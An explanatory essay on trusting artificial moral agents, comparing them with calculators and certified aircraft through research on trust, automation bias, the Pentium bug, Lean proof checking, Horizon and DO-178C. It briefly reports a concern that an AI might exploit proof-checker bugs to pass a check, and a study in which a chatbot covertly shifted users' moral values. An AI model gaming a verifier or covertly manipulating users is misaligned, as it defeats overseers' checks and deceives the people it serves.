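# Can artificial moral agents be trusted like calculators and certified aircraft?

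## What it means to trust a machine that makes moral decisions

An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes moral decisions and acts on them without a person deciding each case. Examples would be a care robot that chooses between respecting a patient's refusal of medicine and calling a nurse, and a driving system that chooses whom to put at risk when it can no longer avoid a collision. The term doesn't imply that the machine is conscious or responsible for what it does. Machine ethics, the field that studies these machines, took shape in the 2000s, and its researchers still dispute whether anyone should build them. A hospital thinking of buying one faces the narrower question of whether the machine deserves trust and how anyone would know.

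Calculators and aircraft are natural comparisons because people already trust them with money and lives. The grounds for that trust differ. Anyone can check a calculator's answer by another method, but passengers can check almost nothing about an aircraft and depend on the people who design, certify and investigate aircraft under strict rules. If either ground applied to moral decisions, trusting an artificial moral agent would be an ordinary engineering problem. Whether either applies depends partly on the kind of machine and partly on what "trust" means.

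### Kinds of moral machine

In 2006 James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed a classification of ethical agents that most of the field still uses. An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose operation has moral consequences, whether or not its makers intended them. His example was the robot jockey, which replaced the young boys who rode racing camels in Qatar. An *implicit ethical agent* behaves well because its designers built safety or honesty into it, such as a cash machine that pays out the right sum. An *explicit ethical agent* represents right and wrong and reasons about them when it makes decisions. A care robot would count if it weighed the harm of a missed dose against the patient's right to refuse. A *full ethical agent* can also justify its judgements, and has the consciousness and free will that people ordinarily ascribe to one another. The standard example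 is an adult human.

Calculators and autopilots are implicit agents at most. They earned trust without having to work out what would be right, so their record is not direct evidence about machines that do. Large language models do not fit neatly into Moor's scheme. They can discuss duties and consequences, but it is hard to tell whether they represent right and wrong in his sense or have only learned the habits of people who do.

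Designers can build morality into a machine in broadly two ways, which Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen describe in *Moral Machines* (2009). In a top-down design, they write moral principles as rules for the machine to apply, such as never giving a drug that a competent patient has refused. An assessor can read these rules, but they may conflict, and someone still has to define terms such as "competent". In a bottom-up design, the machine is a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on examples. It may handle unforeseen cases, but nobody can simply read off the rule it follows.

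Hybrid designs combine learned components with written rules. A learned component might judge from a patient's speech whether she is competent, and a written rule might then forbid the robot to override her if she is. An assessor has to examine how the parts work together as well as each part separately. Even a robot proven to obey the rule could override a competent patient if the learned component wrongly classed her as confused.

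### Trust and reliance

Most philosophers start from a distinction that Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) between trusting people and merely relying on them. She argued that when we trust people, we rely on their goodwill. Without that trust, "we can still rely where we no longer trust," she wrote. For example, after someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, customers may keep buying there because they have no other shop. They count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off and on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits.

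Trust and reliance differ in what can happen when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Baier remarks that if he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, still less betrayed them. People who trust someone can be let down or betrayed. Later philosophers tended to shorten Baier's test to betrayal alone. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* corrects this misreading, since Baier's own wording allows for people to be let down without being betrayed.

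Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, turned this test on AI. His target was the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy as well as its makers. On the accounts that Ryan accepts, A trusts B to do X only under five conditions:

- A is confident that B will do X.
- A believes that B is competent to do it.
- A is vulnerable to what B does.
- A could feel betrayed if B failed.
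- A thinks that B acts from goodwill, or from a commitment to what B ought to do.

AI can meet the conditions on confidence, competence and vulnerability, but Ryan argues that it fails the other two because it feels nothing about people counting on it and cannot bear responsibility for a breach. Some theorists hold that trust is only a rational prediction from past conduct, and on that account AI would qualify. Ryan replies that such prediction is reliance, not trust. He borrows the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff decently because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour quite well, but they would still be wrong to trust him.

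Ryan was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. Systems have since become far more capable, but that does not obviously affect his argument, which depends on whether AI can feel and be held responsible. He also has the practical worry that if people call an AI product trustworthy, its makers may find it easier to blame the product when it does harm.

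Herman Tavani, a philosopher of technology, takes the other side. In *Levels of trust in the context of machine ethics* (2015), he argues that people can have trust relationships with artificial agents at different levels, which correspond loosely to Moor's four kinds. The level depends on how autonomous the machine is, how much the person stands to lose, and whether the two interact directly. Tavani builds on earlier work with Jeff Buechner, in which they argued that a person can trust a whole network of people, organisations and software, much as a resident trusts a city without having particular citizens in mind. Their example is an eBay auction. Ryan thinks this example mixes two attitudes, because users trust the company and the people in it but rely on the website.

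One of Tavani's scenarios shows how little can separate betrayal from disappointment. A robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot refuses to drive through a red light, although the owner's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, and the owner feels let down. Tavani grants that calling this betrayal would be unfair, since the program left the robot no alternative, and Ryan treats this as a concession. On Baier's wording, feeling let down is already a mark of trust. But the feeling can be misplaced, and Tavani himself ends up calling it disappointment.

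A more recent defence does not depend on feelings. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argued in 2023 that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and that artefacts have obligations of a kind. These are the norms that come with the purpose an artefact was made for, or with the useful effects that explain why people keep it. On this view, a good calculator could be literally trustworthy. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) summarises the proposal but is unconvinced that a tool can have commitments in the relevant sense. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) takes a position closer to Ryan's. It argues that a robot can disappoint people because it malfunctions or because they overestimated it, and that this is a failure of reliance.

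Someone who has to assess a machine doesn't need to settle the dispute. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* draws on the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, for whom trusting a person means giving up the final judgement about where he deserves trust. An assessor keeps that judgement and looks for evidence. She needs trust in the engineer's sense, which is confidence that a system will do what it should. In Baier's terms, this is reliance based on good grounds.

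The absence of goodwill is a bigger problem, however, for moral machines than for calculators, because a calculator has no discretion to misuse and an artificial moral agent has a good deal. Baier observes that when we trust someone with something we value, we usually leave them some discretion over how to look after it. In her example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped, however kind the intention, and normal people pick up the cues that mark such limits. Between people, goodwill and shared understanding cover much of what instructions leave out. Someone assessing an artificial moral agent cannot rely on goodwill to fill those gaps.

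A good record alone is not enough to justify trusting a moral machine. In Alvin Goldman's 1976 account, a reliable belief-forming process gets things right in the cases that actually arise and would also get them right in relevant cases that have not arisen. An assessor needs a moral machine to meet both conditions, and the second is harder to check.

### Felt trust and warranted trust

Warranted trust is trust that rests on good evidence about the system. Many people trust machines without it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe overtrust as placing more trust in a system than its real capabilities and reliability warrant. Their starting example is a 1992 flight simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning.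 Three quarters of them did so, even though the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish operators who never look at evidence against the machine's output, which is a kind of negligence, from those who see it and defer to the machine anyway. Reminding the second group to check the instruments would change little. People also sometimes make the opposite error, rejecting an algorithm's advice after watching it make a mistake, even where it outperforms human judgement.

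*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes the best-known demonstration of overtrust in robots, a staged fire. Paul Robinette and colleagues asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a robot to a conference room. The robot was marked "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. With several, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Then, while the volunteers sat behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot was pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

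In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it guide badly minutes before. People hesitated when it made errors during the emergency itself, but some still followed its directions to a darkened room with furniture blocking the way.

It is less clear how much this result shows. Robinette's team suspected that time pressure had led the students to see the robot as an authority figure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the team also considered that the students may have sensed there was no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. Alan Wagner, a member of the team, later warned in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that researchers cannot assume laboratory results show how people react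 in a real emergency.

People have been much less obedient in other set-ups. Wagner mentions another group's trial in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports a simulation in which most subjects followed a crowd they saw running towards a different exit. The 2016 experiment shows that people may follow a machine they have just seen fail, but not how often they do so in general.

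#### Moral advice

Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl have run a series of experiments on decisions that, unlike finding an exit, are moral. The machine only advises and the person still decides, so the experiments bear on artificial moral agents indirectly, by showing how carefully people examine a machine's moral judgement before acting on it.

In Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's *Zombies in the Loop?* (2022), participants imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger. In one version, they were a recruiter who found the stranger better qualified but felt an obligation to the friend. An adviser then told them that favouring the friend was either acceptable or unacceptable. When the adviser was an impartial person, approval raised the share who favoured the friend from 23% to 43%. When it was an algorithm imitating impartial people, the share rose from 20% to 34%, and the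 difference between the two advisers was not statistically significant. Telling participants that nobody knew what the algorithm based its advice on made little difference.

Then the researchers gave participants a reason for distrust. Advice from an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals still swayed their decisions, while advice from a convicted criminal had no visible effect. This is the most striking result of the series, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the team ran the algorithm half of the experiment first and the human half afterwards, and assigned people at random only within each half.

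Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it, in varying words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), they showed each participant one of these answers and then posed a trolley problem. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Among people who knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing him if it had argued for the sacrifice, and 25% if it had argued against. Of all participants, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without advice. The analysis covers only the 767 people, out of 1,851, who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice.

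ChatGPT's advice sways people's moral judgments even when it gives no arguments. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), three researchers analyzed responses from 1,269 people, some of whom saw only a bare recommendation. When ChatGPT gave reasons, 70% approved of pushing the stranger if it advised doing so and 27% if it advised against. Without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%. The researchers infer that people find a dilemma unpleasant and that any advice offers an easy way out. Participants who followed ChatGPT did so even though they rated its moral authority lower than others rated a "moral advisor" who had given identical advice.

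The effect does not appear everywhere. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, repeated the test in Japan and added a group that received no advice, which the 2023 study lacked. Advice shifted judgements about switching the trolley to a track where it would kill one person. It made no significant difference in the bridge version, where the American study had found a large effect. Ikeda suggests that judgements backed by strong negative emotions are harder to change. People who habitually fear making a wrong decision were the most open to advice, and their openness was unrelated to how much they said they trusted AI.

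*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) used moral dilemmas in a version of Solomon Asch's classic test, in which a group's wrong answers put pressure on a single participant. With 165 participants, an AI that explained its choices swayed people about as much as a human majority did, even though its answers went against generally accepted moral norms. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their views. The shifts were large, between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, and were even larger two weeks later. The participants did not notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Neither sample is big, and people may well sway one another just as easily.

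People's willingness to follow a machine is poor evidence that it deserves to be followed, or even that they trust it. An assessor therefore cannot substitute user acceptance for an examination of the machine. Keeping a person in charge of the final decision does not help much either if that person tends to go along with whatever the machine recommends.

### Verification, validation and certification

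Engineers have names for the parts of such an examination, and a hospital pill dispenser can illustrate them. Suppose its makers write down one requirement: when a patient refuses a dose, the dispenser waits ten minutes, offers the dose again, and alerts a nurse after a second refusal.

*Verification* is showing that the dispenser meets this requirement, at midnight and on a low battery as well as in the demonstration. *Validation* is showing that the requirement is the one people need. A doctor might object that ten minutes is too long for some drugs, or a patient might object that she is entitled to refuse without anyone calling the staff. The dispenser could pass every verification test and still wrong her, because its makers set the wrong requirement. *Certification* is a formal statement by an authorised body that the dispenser meets a standard. A buyer can rely on it only for what the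 standard requires and the body actually checked.

Further study could settle the doctor's medical objection, but people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about the patient's moral one. Most of the difficult requirements for an artificial moral agent are like the patient's objection.

An assessor can start from the calculator and the certified aircraft, to see what their good name actually rests on. The work on the moral machine itself then falls into five steps:

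1. Decide which moral choices the machine will make, and fix what counts as right in them.
2. Prove that it keeps to its moral rules, where it has written rules, and test its judgement where it learned that judgement from data.
3. Check that the system in use is the same one that passed.
4. Have an authorised body certify it against a standard.
5. Release it in stages, investigate its failures, and correct the earlier steps in the light of what the investigators find.

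## Why we trust a calculator

Most people who use a calculator never check its answers, but their trust is warranted because anyone who doubts an answer can check it, and people with a greater need for accuracy have been checking for decades. Checking works because every sum has an exact right answer, verifying it takes little effort, and the machine computes the same function each time.

### An exact definition

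Even in arithmetic, the right answer sometimes has to be defined. One third has no finite expansion in decimal or binary, so a machine with a fixed number of digits has to return an approximation. For many years computer makers used incompatible number formats, and two machines could give different answers to the same division without either being clearly wrong. The IEEE 754 standard settled the matter in 1985, and most computers have followed it since. *Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) recounts how the standard grew out of the design of an Intel chip. Pocket calculators usually work in decimal and have their own conventions, but spreadsheets and phones rely on IEEE 754.

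The standard's central rule is correct rounding, which gives every pair of inputs to a basic operation such as division one right answer. The machine must return the exact answer rounded once to the nearest number it can hold. If the exact answer lies halfway between two such numbers, the usual rule picks the one whose last binary digit is 0.

The rule even settles which inexact answers are right. In most programming languages, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. The standard requires this answer rather than 0.3, although it looks like a fault. Neither 0.1 nor 0.2 has a finite binary form, so the machine adds the nearest numbers it can hold. Their exact sum falls halfway between two neighbouring numbers that the machine can hold, and the even-digit rule selects the larger one.

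### A cheap check on a fixed function

A test oracle is any way of telling whether a system's answer in a test is right. Division has a very good one, because a tester can multiply the quotient by the divisor and check that the result matches the original number, within the permitted rounding. The tester can also compare the answer with that of a second computer of a different make. Neither method requires the tester to know how the first machine divides.

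A tester who can check each answer quickly can sometimes try every input. A function of one 32-bit number, such as a square root, has 2³² possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion. At a million tests a second, she can test them all in about 72 minutes and doesn't have to infer anything from a sample. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ input pairs, which would take 585 years even at a billion tests a second. With two 64-bit numbers there are 2¹²⁸ pairs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which would take more than 10²² years at that rate. When there are too many inputs to test, a tester can only try a sample, and certainty requires a proof.

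Testing also depends on the function staying the same. Test results for one chip apply to that chip later, and to every other chip of the same design, only because the function is the same in each case.

### The Pentium division bug

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993 with a division circuit about twice as fast as its predecessor's. The older chip did long division one binary digit at a time. The Pentium worked in base four, which gives two binary digits per step. It looked up each digit of the answer in a table of 2,048 entries, using the leading digits of the divisor and of the current remainder. The possible digits were −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If one digit was a little too big, a negative digit in the next step could make up for it. But five entries that should have held 2 held 0, and the method cannot recover from an error of that size.

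Intel said in 1994 that a faulty script had left out the five entries. Thirty years later Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope, worked out the table from the pattern of transistors, and found 16 entries missing, 11 of them harmless. He attributes the missing entries to a mathematical mistake in defining the table.

Intel's testers found the Pentium's division fault in May 1994. It affected about one division in 9 billion, so the company judged it trivial and quietly corrected the design. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor at Lynchburg College, noticed errors in his work on twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. He traced them to the division 1/824633702441, which came out wrong on three Pentiums but right on his older computers. Intel's support staff dismissed his report, and he emailed a dozen magazines and individuals. The trade press had reported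 the story by 7 November and CNN by 22 November. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could convince one of its engineers that they needed the accuracy. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and a week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

Nicely could show that the Pentium divided incorrectly without access to Intel's design or any standing with the company, because nobody could dispute the correct value of 1/824633702441. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar circuits, worked out from the wrong answers alone how the Pentium divided and why it failed.

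People disagreed about how much the fault mattered. The software firm PVS-Studio quotes a statement in which Intel estimated that an ordinary spreadsheet user would encounter it about once in 27,000 years. *30 year old Pentium FDIV bug tracked down in the silicon*, from Tom's Hardware, cites IBM's estimate of once every 24 days. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt described a case in which it would occur about every three milliseconds. At one failure in 9 billion divisions, Intel's figure corresponds to roughly 900 divisions a day, far fewer than a machine doing heavy calculation performs. The numbers people actually divide are also not random. So even with an exact definition of the right answer, a failure rate measured on random inputs doesn't give the failure rate in use.

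Random testing would have found this bug fairly quickly, since 9 billion divisions take two and a half hours at a million a second. Hand-picked tests can do worse, because designers see no reason to test a table entry that they believe no calculation can reach. But a fault a trillion times rarer would escape random testing too.

A proof can cover cases that no tester will reach, as the Pentium's method of division shows. Each step starts with p/d between −8/3 and 8/3, where p is the current remainder and d is the divisor. The method looks up a digit q in a table, subtracts it from p/d to get a result between −2/3 and 2/3, and multiplies that by four, which returns it to the starting range. If every table entry that a calculation can reach holds a suitable digit, no step can leave that range. For example, if p/d is 2.6, the correct digit, 2, leaves 0.6, and the next step starts at 2.4. The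 faulty digit, 0, leaves 2.6, so the next step starts at 10.4, and no digit up to 2 can bring it back into range.

Someone who wants to prove the divider right can therefore examine 2,048 table entries instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of numbers. A full proof must also cover things like the final rounding and a quirk of the Pentium's fast adder, which sometimes made the circuit read the entry just below the intended one. After the recall, Intel and the rest of the industry made much more use of formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. *The Pentium FDIV bug and recall* credits formal verification with catching several bugs in the later Pentium 4 that could have led to a similar incident. These proofs cover only the design, so manufacturers still have to test individual chips for physical defects.

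### Checking a producer that nobody understands

A division circuit is simple enough for engineers to prove the whole machine correct. Nobody can do that for a large AI system, but such a proof is unnecessary if the system's answers can be checked one by one. The most striking example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

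On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The next day the maintainers of the language it was written in certified it as correct, although nobody yet understood it (Cornelißen, 2026, *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*).

Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check is the same whether a careful mathematician or an erratic machine wrote the proof.

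The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they checked Alpöge's proof. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same exported proof. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is the same as the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. They worked on an inert export, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

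The checks took little computing time for such an important result. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the fastest checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80. He ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool based on the same AI that had helped to find the proof. That would be a conflict of interest for a human referee, but it matters little here because he published the files, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without Claude.

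People who accept the result still have to trust the checker and the statement of the theorem.

The checker is the easier of the two. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which has to approve every proof. People had found very few serious bugs in it for years, but in 2026 AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen an AI do this unless someone explicitly asked it to. He still built a checker, con-leche, with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. It was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Using several checkers also helps, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others.

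No proof checker can verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a small example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of at least 3. Buzzard writes a version in Lean that doesn't exclude zero. It is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. Nobody could prove that version, so people would notice the mistake. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because Lean may accept its proof.

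The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. Its formal statement takes one line on top of Mathlib's definitions. Loeffler and Stoll had published it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so Alpöge could not have tailored it to his proof. Other theorems are harder to state. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Buzzard, its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in mid-November he had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that same month. About 290 came with Lean code, but in about 38 of those the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

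Lean thus does nearly all the verification and leaves validation to people, who can manage it when the requirement fits on one line and experts agreed on it beforehand.

### Horizon

The British Post Office treated an accounting system as if it were a calculator. From 1999 its branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a networked system from Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmaster who ran the branch and prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Faults in the software led to hundreds of wrongful convictions, as SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) notes.

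The law made these prosecutions easier. Until 1999 a statute required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. Its repeal left courts with a common-law presumption. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes it as the presumption "that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary".

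This rule is sensible for a calculator, because a defendant who thinks the prosecution's sum is wrong can redo it. Under Horizon, a branch's true balance was also a definite number, but sub-postmasters often could not get the complete and accurate transaction records needed to work it out. Fujitsu also kept changing the software, and in 2019 the High Court found that its staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Unlike Nicely, who could repeat his division on an older computer, a sub-postmaster had only her own word against Horizon's figures. Under the presumption, she had to produce evidence of a fault inside a system that she could not examine.

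Horizon's problems went beyond its scale and complexity. Its predecessor, Capture, ran on single computers from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the postmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that Capture's program "was wrong" too, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The Post Office was then opposing the first appeal against a Capture conviction, which was on its way to the Court of Appeal.

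Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) proposed three tiers of scrutiny, from regulated devices that follow fixed rules to complex probabilistic systems. This would keep something like the old presumption only for machines that resemble calculators.

On 10 March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption and require courts to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable where a party had reasonable grounds to challenge it. Ministers had worried that computers are now so common in criminal cases that a stricter rule could burden the courts. Lord Arbuthnot replied, in Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and "their criminal processes have not ground to a halt".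 He had the impression that the minister would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts work. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, which left the presumption in place. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, left the parts on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged.

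Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how someone harmed by a computer's error could make a case without proper access to the system. The same question applies to a patient who objects to a care robot's decision. The robot's workings could be as obscure as those of the AI behind the Riemann proof if three conditions were met. People would have to settle beforehand what counts as a right decision. Someone who didn't trust the robot would have to be able to check its decision with reasonable effort and without its help. And the robot would have to go on deciding the way it did when people checked it. Anyone can confirm the hospital pill dispenser's ten-minute wait with a clock, but there is no agreed way to tell whether it should have called the nurse.

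## Why we trust a certified aircraft

An airline passenger cannot examine the aircraft's systems, just as a sub-postmaster could not examine Horizon, so she relies on engineers and regulators. Under their best-known standard, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can give evidence that pumps and wiring meet this standard, but they cannot do so for complex flight software before the aircraft enters service. Regulators certify the software anyway, and its record is very good.

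### From hazards to a number

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out the usual procedure for large aircraft. The manufacturer lists what the aircraft and its systems have to do, such as slowing down on the runway. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers then ask what would happen if each function stopped, went wrong, or started when it shouldn't. They put each failure condition into one of five classes according to its effects, and the class determines how rare the condition has to be.

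| Class | Typical effect | Required rarity | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | May be "probable" | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | "Remote" | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | "Extremely remote" | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
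| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | "Extremely improbable" | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure to happen to any aircraft of that type in the whole life of the fleet.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that these systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard together was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, which is once in a billion hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still uses the same values.

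Engineers can show that hardware meets this target without testing an aircraft for a billion hours, by testing parts separately and multiplying the results. Suppose a backup valve has a one in 1,000 chance of having failed unnoticed, and the main valve fails once in a million hours. If the two failures are independent, both valves are out of action about once in a billion hours. Tests of ordinary length can support each of the two smaller claims.

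The FAA does not let manufacturers rely only on multiplying failure probabilities. Manufacturers have to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. They also have to look for common causes of failure, such as a fire or a maintenance error that disables a valve and its backup at once. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

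### How software gets its level

Software doesn't wear out, so when it fails, the cause is a mistake in the requirements, design or code that was there from the first flight. Engineers used to find such mistakes by testing a system exhaustively, and the FAA still accepts this for simple systems. For complex systems, it accepts "development assurance" instead, which means controlling and checking the work at every stage, more strictly where a mistake could do more harm.

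The usual rulebook for software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as one acceptable way to satisfy the regulations. The hazard assessment determines the software's level: A if its failure could contribute to a catastrophe, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for those with no effect on safety. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives flight controls and autopilots as examples of level A, braking systems of level B and flight management systems of level C.

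Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. At level A, developers must link every line of code to a requirement and test every requirement, and someone other than the author must check the work for many of the objectives. A learned system has no lines of code that correspond to individual requirements, which is one reason the European regulator, EASA, is working on different rules for AI.

Developers must also measure how thoroughly their tests exercised the code. At level C, the tests have to run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A also requires *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

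Suppose that a program deploys the spoilers, the panels on the wings that help an aircraft to slow down after landing. It does so if the pilot has armed them and either the landing gear is carrying weight or the wheels are spinning. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Armed | Weight on gear | Wheels spinning | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
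| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the spoilers are armed, and their outcomes differ. Tests 1 and 3 isolate weight on the gear in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the spinning wheels. According to LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination would take 2ⁿ. With 20 conditions, that is at least 21 tests instead of about a million. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports an industry survey in which many developers regarded MC/DC as difficult and exorbitantly expensive.

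MC/DC can show that a condition in the code has no effect or was never tested, but not that a requirement is wrong. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. Its software held back the ground spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear struts registered weight, as required, and the delay contributed to the accident. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, use this case to argue that requirements are the weak point of flight software.

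We also cannot infer from the level how often the software will fail. DO-178C states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, but nobody who certifies it has shown that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

### How much testing a claim needs

The obvious alternative is to run the software for a long time and count the failures. Suppose that it fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is then e^(−λn). If λ is high, a long run without failures would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of such luck falls to 5%:

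e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 hours without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 hours. To claim a rate below one in a billion hours, she needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of testing one unit. A thousand units running day and night would need 342 years. A single failure would invalidate the result, and so would a change to the software, unless she could show that the change didn't matter.

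Airlines cannot supply the missing hours either. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years, which implies about 100 million flight hours. Even if the whole fleet reached retirement without the failure, the formula would support a bound of only three failures per 100 million hours, 30 times weaker than the target.

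#### Butler and Finelli

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the classic case against measuring such rates in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. They also calculated the expected time to the first failure, not how long a run without failures would have to be. For one unit, that time is 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 units it is 114 years, and they thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten units.

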